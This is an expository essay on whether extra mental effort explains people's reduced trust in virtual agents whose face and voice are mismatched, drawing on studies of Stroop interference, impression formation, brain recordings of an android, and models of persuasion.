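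Sounding artificial has drawbacks, however. The metallic voice in Schreibelmayr and Mara's experiment was the eeriest of the five, and some people found the edited voice in the travel videos hard to understand. Both problems arose because the researchers had distorted the voices, so a clear voice that merely sounds like a machine should do less harm. People liked Otto less with the older Apple voice, but any loss of trust was small. Telling people that they are hearing a machine may do even less harm, since Schreibelmayr and Mara's listeners preferred the most humanlike voice despite being told that it was a robot's.

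A designer can match an agent's voice to its appearance and still make it recognisable as artificial by giving an openly artificial character an artificial voice. In Gong and Nass's study, students trusted a wholly synthetic interviewer as much as a real man. These goals conflict more for photorealistic avatars, because an artificial voice would not match the face. A visible label would identify the avatar as artificial while keeping the voice and face matched, although people might stop noticing it.

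These measures don't stop fraudsters, who have no reason to label a cloned voice or make it sound artificial. If every honest company did so, people might even come to treat a natural voice as proof that they were talking to a person, which would make a clone of a relative's voice asking for money harder to doubt. Kuch and colleagues suggest that families agree on a code word, which would still work however good the clones become.

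## Does extra mental effort explain the loss of trust?

In Gong and Nass's first study, students who met mismatched interviewers trusted them less and took longer to judge them. A simple explanation for both findings is that a mismatched agent is harder to make sense of, and people trust it less because of that difficulty.

When an agent has a human face and a synthetic voice, the face suggests a person but the voice suggests a machine. Neither category fits the whole agent, so the viewer can't rely on a ready-made impression and has to judge the face and voice separately, which takes longer. The viewer experiences this difficulty as confusion or discomfort and trusts the agent less as a result.

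Gong and Nass argued for most of this explanation, but they did not claim that mental effort itself makes people distrustful, and there is much less evidence for that step. They presented slower judgement and lower trust as two results of inconsistency, and used research on lying to explain the lower trust.

### Why conflicting cues slow people down

The classic evidence comes from an experiment J. R. Stroop published in 1935. On average, 100 students took 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 printed squares, but 110 seconds to name the ink colour of words that meant a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. People can hardly help reading the word, and its meaning interferes with naming the ink. However, conflicting ink slowed the reading of 100 words by only about two seconds, probably because people have far more practice reading words than naming colours.

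Similar conflicts arise in speech. Gong and Nass describe experiments in which people were slower to repeat the word "high" when they heard it at a low pitch, and slower to identify a speaker's gender when a man said "girl".

An agent with the wrong voice may cause interference of this kind, but the comparison is loose. In Stroop's test, people must suppress a wrong answer that competes with the right one, whereas a student deciding whether an interviewer is reliable has no competing answer to suppress. Stroop also measured speed rather than liking, so the experiment is not evidence that people dislike what slows them down.

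Research on impressions of people comes closer. In *The informational basis of social judgements* (Schul, Burnstein and Martinez, 1983), students judged a hypothetical person from trait descriptions, some of them inconsistent. Inconsistent descriptions took much longer to judge than consistent ones when they were informative, but the difference was considerably smaller when they were uninformative. For example, someone hiring an accountant might puzzle longer over a candidate who is careful but forgetful than over one who is sporty but lazy.

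Schul and colleagues concluded that people do the extra mental work of reconciling inconsistent information only when they need both pieces for a judgement. If distrust of a mismatched agent depends on this work, it can't be as automatic as Clifford Nass suggested.

The same finding might explain why a mismatch has more effect in some tasks than in others. People about to confess a secret care whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and people who want to hear about a novel care much less. But Gong and Nass's students were almost as slow to judge the mismatched book presenters as the mismatched interviewers. Perhaps the questionnaire made the mismatch informative by asking what the presenter was like.

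### Does the impression break into parts?

The idea that a mismatch makes people judge a speaker piece by piece comes from *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (Fiske and Neuberg, 1990). The continuum runs from impressions based on a category, such as "nurse", and whatever people associate with it, to impressions built from the person's own attributes. Most impressions fall somewhere between. Freeman and Ambady (2014) explain in *The Dynamic Interactive Model of Person Construal* that models of this type treat the category as the default because it saves effort. People move towards judging piece by piece when they want to be accurate, or when someone fits the category badly.

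*Category based and attribute based reactions to others* shows how researchers can tell whether people judge someone by category or by individual attributes. Participants first rated how likeable they found individual occupations and traits. In a later session, they rated people described by an occupation and several traits. The researchers then compared the rating of each person with the earlier ratings of that person's occupation and traits. The correlations were consistent with people relying more on the occupation when the description is easy to categorise, and more on the traits when it isn't.

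Researchers could run a similar test with agents. Participants would rate faces and voices separately, then in combination. If a mismatch makes people form separate impressions of the face and voice, the separate ratings should predict the combined rating more accurately for mismatched agents than for matched ones.

Gong and Nass's results cast some doubt on the idea that extra mental effort explains the loss of trust. The women, unlike the men, disliked the mismatched interviewers. But how much the women liked the actor's voice depended on which face it came with, while the men liked it equally well with either. Either the women had not separated the face from the voice, or their dislike of the interviewer had spread to the face and voice alike.

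A piecemeal judgement need not be harsh, either. Fiske and Neuberg wanted their model to help reduce the influence of stereotypes, and a person who escapes an unflattering stereotype may benefit from the extra thought. Their model can explain why people take longer to judge a mismatched agent, but not why they judge it less favourably.

### How difficulty could turn into distrust

Processing fluency, or how easily people take something in, could explain why mismatched agents lose trust. People tend to judge what is easy to process more favourably. For example, they are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, or one printed in a colour that is easy to read. The usual explanation is that people notice the ease without knowing its source, and take it as a sign that the statement is true. On this account, people would notice that a mismatched agent was hard to process, and mistake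 the difficulty for a fault in its character.

In *Stereotype Efficiency Reconsidered*, Sherman, Lee and colleagues describe information that fits a stereotype as "conceptually fluent", meaning that people can understand it even with little attention to spare. They can then turn their attention to what doesn't fit. A mismatched voice might attract attention in the same way, but people often pay attention to things they like, so the extra attention alone may not explain a loss of trust.

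The eeriest faces in MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's experiment were also the easiest to classify, so people don't necessarily like a face because it is easy to process. Ease of processing may still matter among equally well-made agents, but it clearly isn't the only influence.

If people mistake difficulty for a fault in the agent, they should lose less trust when they know where the difficulty comes from. Researchers could tell half the participants in advance that the face and voice come from different programs and take some getting used to. This warning should restore some trust if fluency is the explanation. Gong and Nass did not warn their student participants, though all of them could say afterwards which parts were artificial.

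If mental effort causes the loss of trust, practice should also reduce that loss. In another of Stroop's experiments, students spent eight days naming the ink colour of conflicting colour words, and their times fell by about a third. The conflict still slowed them, but much less. Someone who talks to the same mismatched agent every morning should likewise find it easier to judge, and so come to trust it more. Gong and Nass's students met their interviewer only once, so their loss of trust might have faded within a week of daily meetings.

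### An android that moves like a machine

Brain recordings can detect extra processing without relying on questionnaire response times. For *The thing that should not be* (2012), Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues scanned 20 people to study what happens when an agent's appearance and movement conflict. They discarded the data from one person who moved too much.

Participants watched two-second clips of a woman, an android and a robot performing actions such as waving or drinking from a cup. The android, Repliee Q2, was a copy of the woman. The robot was the same machine with its outer surface removed or covered to expose metal and wires, so both moved in the same mechanical way. Only the android combined a human appearance with mechanical movement.

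The researchers used a technique called repetition suppression. Brain areas that process something usually respond less when it is repeated immediately, and the size of the drop indicates what those areas are sensitive to. The drop was much larger for the android in one area, found on both sides of the brain, that connects regions for seeing actions with regions for performing them.

| Fall in response when a clip repeated (% signal change) | Human | Android | Robot |
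|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Right side | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Saygin and colleagues think the android produced a larger prediction error, the difference between what the brain predicts and what the person sees. The brain has learned from a lifetime of experience to expect something that looks human to move like a human. When the same clip appears again, the movement is no longer unexpected and the brain's response drops. Doubt about whether the android was human probably doesn't explain the result, because participants knew from the start which agents were robots.

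The experiment didn't include a machine that looks mechanical but moves like a person, so it can't show whether mismatch caused the android's high score. Appearance and movement could instead have separate effects. On the left side, a human appearance might add about 0.5 to the drop and human movement might reduce it by about 0.4. The android would then score highest because it has the human appearance that increases the drop without the human movement that reduces it. In that case, the missing version should score slightly below zero. If mismatch is the cause, that version should score high, as the android did. An animated figure could be used to test this because it can reproduce human movement exactly, which Repliee Q2 couldn't.

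The link to trust is even less direct. Saygin and colleagues didn't ask participants how eerie or trustworthy the agents seemed, and they say their data can't establish that prediction error causes the uncanny valley. They also point out that prediction error isn't the same as conscious surprise. A brain area could do extra work without the person noticing, but the fluency explanation requires people to feel some difficulty.

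No single brain area marks every conflict of this kind, either. *Subthalamic nucleus detects unnatural android movement* links unnatural movement to a different structure, the subthalamic nucleus, deep in the brain.

### What the N400 can show

In *Matching embodied conversational agent appearance to message emotion enhances persuasion in eHealth*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion as well as brain activity. They recorded electrical signals from the brains of 42 people who saw health agents. The agents looked either professional or casual, and their messages were neutral or positive in tone.

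One of these signals was the N400, a negative change in voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after someone encounters a word or picture. It is larger when the item fits its context badly. In the sentence "She stirred her coffee with a sock", the last word would produce a larger N400 than "spoon" would. Because the signal appears in under half a second, it can show that someone has registered a poor fit before they have time to think about a rating. It can't show whether the poor fit bothers them, and it can't easily distinguish a contradiction from something merely unusual. A doctor who gushes might produce a larger N400 simply because people have met more doctors who speak neutrally.

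Tang and colleagues found a smaller N400 when a professional-looking agent gave a neutral message, which they interpret as less mental conflict. This combination was also the most persuasive. Few other studies link easier processing of an agent's cues to persuasion, so the result is important for the effort account.

But matching may not be why one combination persuaded best. People may prefer a professional appearance in any health agent and a neutral tone in any health message, in which case the agent with both would persuade best even if matching made no difference. The stronger test is whether a positive tone helped a casual agent more than a professional one. The study also varied dress and manner rather than realism, so it can't show how people process a human face with a synthetic voice.

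The professional agent with the neutral message also produced a larger late positive potential, a slower brain response that Tang and colleagues take as a sign of greater attention. If they are right, people found this agent easier to make sense of and then paid more attention to it. A good match may let people put less effort into understanding the speaker and more into the message, which is different from saying that they trust an agent because it makes them think less.

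### Two effects of a mismatch, or a chain?

A mismatch could slow people down and separately make them distrustful, in which case the extra effort would not explain the loss of trust. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the mismatch's effect on trust occurs through mental effort.

The table gives results for two imaginary experiments. In both, a mismatch increases the average judgement time from 4 seconds to 5 and lowers average trust from 5.0 to 4.4. With each version of the agent, half the participants are half a second faster than the average for that version and half are half a second slower.

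| Average trust | Matched, 3.5 seconds | Matched, 4.5 seconds | Mismatched, 4.5 seconds | Mismatched, 5.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort explains most of the loss | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Effort explains none of it | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The averages for matched and mismatched agents are the same in both experiments, but the results differ among people who took the same time. In the top row, people who took 4.5 seconds trusted the mismatched agent only 0.2 points less than the matched one. With either agent, each extra second goes with a 0.4-point loss of trust, so the one-second delay accounts for 0.4 of the total 0.6-point loss. In the bottom row, people who took 4.5 seconds still trusted the mismatched agent 0.6 points less. Slow participants trusted a given agent as much as fast ones did, so the delay explains none of the loss.

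Gong and Nass had both measurements for all 80 students but analysed them separately. They did not report whether the students who took longest were also the least trusting, so their results could fit either row. Mismatches slowed men about as much as women, but only the women came to dislike the interviewers, so delay alone evidently isn't enough to produce dislike.

*Never say never* used mediation analysis to examine other qualities of an agent, one designed to motivate physiotherapy patients. People rated the agent as more persuasive when it had an assertive and expressive character, and how assertive and expressive they found it accounted for the whole effect in the analysis. The study did not test mismatch or mental effort, and it measured how persuasive the agent seemed rather than whether anyone changed their mind.

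Even a link between extra effort and lower trust would not show that the effort caused the distrust. Gong and Nass put the trust questions at the start of the questionnaire and included the time spent on them in the judging time. A student who felt uneasy about the interviewer may have hesitated over whether to call it "safe", in which case distrust caused the delay. Cautious people may also be both slower and less trusting, whichever agent they meet.

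Researchers could test this by varying effort directly. They could give half the participants a second task, such as remembering a long number, while they meet a matched or mismatched agent, or they could make an agent's captions hard to read. If difficulty of any kind lowers trust, people should also trust a matched agent less when its captions are hard to read. If they lose trust only in mismatched agents, they are reacting to what the mismatch means to them.

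Eye movements partly show where people direct their attention. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* found that a humanlike appearance and sympathetic replies together increased initial trust in a medical chatbot more than their separate effects would suggest. The study distinguishes this gain in trust from any combined effect on visual attention, so trust can apparently change without a matching change in where people look. However, looking at something isn't the same as struggling to understand it.

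### Other reasons to distrust a mismatched agent

Several other explanations also predict that people will trust a mismatched agent less. They differ over what should make the loss smaller.

| Explanation | Why trust falls | What should reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Processing effort | The agent is hard to judge | Practice with the agent |
| Suspicion of deception | One cue seems to expose another as false | Good reason to think the agent has nothing to hide |
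| Violated expectations | The agent falls short of what its face or voice led people to expect | Knowing what to expect |
| Eeriness | The agent is unsettling | A less humanlike design |
| Distraction | The mismatch draws attention away from the message | A simpler message |

Suspicion has the most support from research on people. Gong and Nass cite a 1971 experiment by Mehrabian in which students who had to deceive someone used assertive language, but spoke more slowly, made more slips and kept more distance. A listener who treats such contradictions as signs of deception will therefore sometimes be right. Gong and Nass also cite a study in which students kept further away from a counsellor whose manner didn't match their words.

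This explains distrust of an angry face that gives praise better than distrust of a human face with a synthetic voice. But people might suspect the designers. A real man's face with a machine's voice could look like an attempt to pass the machine off as a person, and a man's voice from an animated head could suggest that someone is hiding behind it. If suspicion is the cause, a mismatch should lower ratings of honesty more than ratings of competence, a difference that extra mental effort gives no obvious reason to expect. Gong and Nass combined items such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" into one score, so their averages can't show whether honesty ratings fell further.

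Violated expectations are harder to separate from effort. According to *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking*, people expect a robot with a human appearance to behave like a human, and find it eerie and cold when it moves mechanically. Saygin's android fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the effort account, because an unexpected movement also takes more processing. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to test an agent that exceeds expectations, such as one with a crude face and an excellent voice. People should trust it more if the direction of the surprise matters, but less if any surprise reduces trust by adding effort. Baldi with the actor's voice was such an agent, and students trusted it less. They may not have thought of the voice as an improvement, though, and Gong and Nass recommended that later studies first measure what people expect.

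Eeriness can't account for all of the lost trust, because Gong and Nass's male students trusted the mismatched interviewers less without finding them stranger. Eeriness also isn't entirely separate from effort. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, 72 people looked at pictures of 60 robots and people, and both odd features and uncertainty about what a figure was provoked aversion. Such uncertainty is a form of difficulty, so an agent could be unsettling partly because it is hard to classify, though MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's results show that this isn't the main cause of eeriness in still faces.

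Distraction explains lost persuasion better than it explains lost trust. A person wondering about an agent's voice may miss what it says. Parmar and colleagues used this idea to explain why their motionless counsellor persuaded people most. It might also explain why people recalled the energy adviser's feedback less accurately when the face contradicted it. But distraction should reduce understanding, and students felt they understood Gong and Nass's book reviews equally well from matched and mismatched presenters.

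These explanations can all be partly right. The same person might react to an agent that gives praise with an angry face because it seems suspicious, and to an android's stiff wave because it violates an expectation.

### How extra effort could weaken or strengthen a message

Even if a mismatch makes people think harder, it won't necessarily make them harder to persuade. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route examine the arguments, while those on the peripheral route rely on simple signs, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. People take the central route when they care about the subject and can concentrate on it.

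A mismatch could make people examine an agent's arguments less closely or more closely. If people use their attention to work out what the agent is, they have less left for its arguments. If the mismatch makes them wary, they may examine the arguments more closely. Or they may hardly consider the arguments and reject the message because the speaker seems odd. The effect on persuasion then depends on how good the arguments are.

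| Effect of the mismatch | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| People think less about the arguments | Less persuasive | More persuasive |
| People think more about the arguments | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| People reject the message because of the speaker | Less persuasive | Less persuasive |

An experiment with only one message can't distinguish these possibilities. If a strong argument becomes less persuasive, for example, the reason could be distraction or dislike of the speaker. A result of no overall effect is also ambiguous, because some listeners may have become more careful while others lost track. Testing matched and mismatched agents with both strong and weak arguments would help, and so would asking people afterwards what they had thought about while listening.

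The model could also explain why trust can fall without persuasion falling. Someone convinced by the arguments for appointing a health care proxy has little need to trust the counsellor who made them, but someone who can't follow the arguments, or doesn't care enough to try, has to decide based on how much they trust the counsellor.

Tang and colleagues use the same model to interpret their brain recordings. They think the professional agent with a neutral message persuaded people by the central route, because it was credible. They think the casual agent with a positive message persuaded people by the peripheral route, through rapport. But a credible appearance is often a peripheral cue, since people can accept advice from someone in a white coat without considering the reasons. People could pay more attention to the professional agent under either route. To show that people were weighing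 the arguments, the researchers would need to find that weak arguments persuaded them less than strong ones.

The route may matter most after the experiment ends. According to the model, opinions people form by thinking through the arguments last longer and influence behaviour more than those that depend on the speaker. Two agents could therefore change people's intentions by the same amount on the day, but lead different numbers of people to sign the form within a month.
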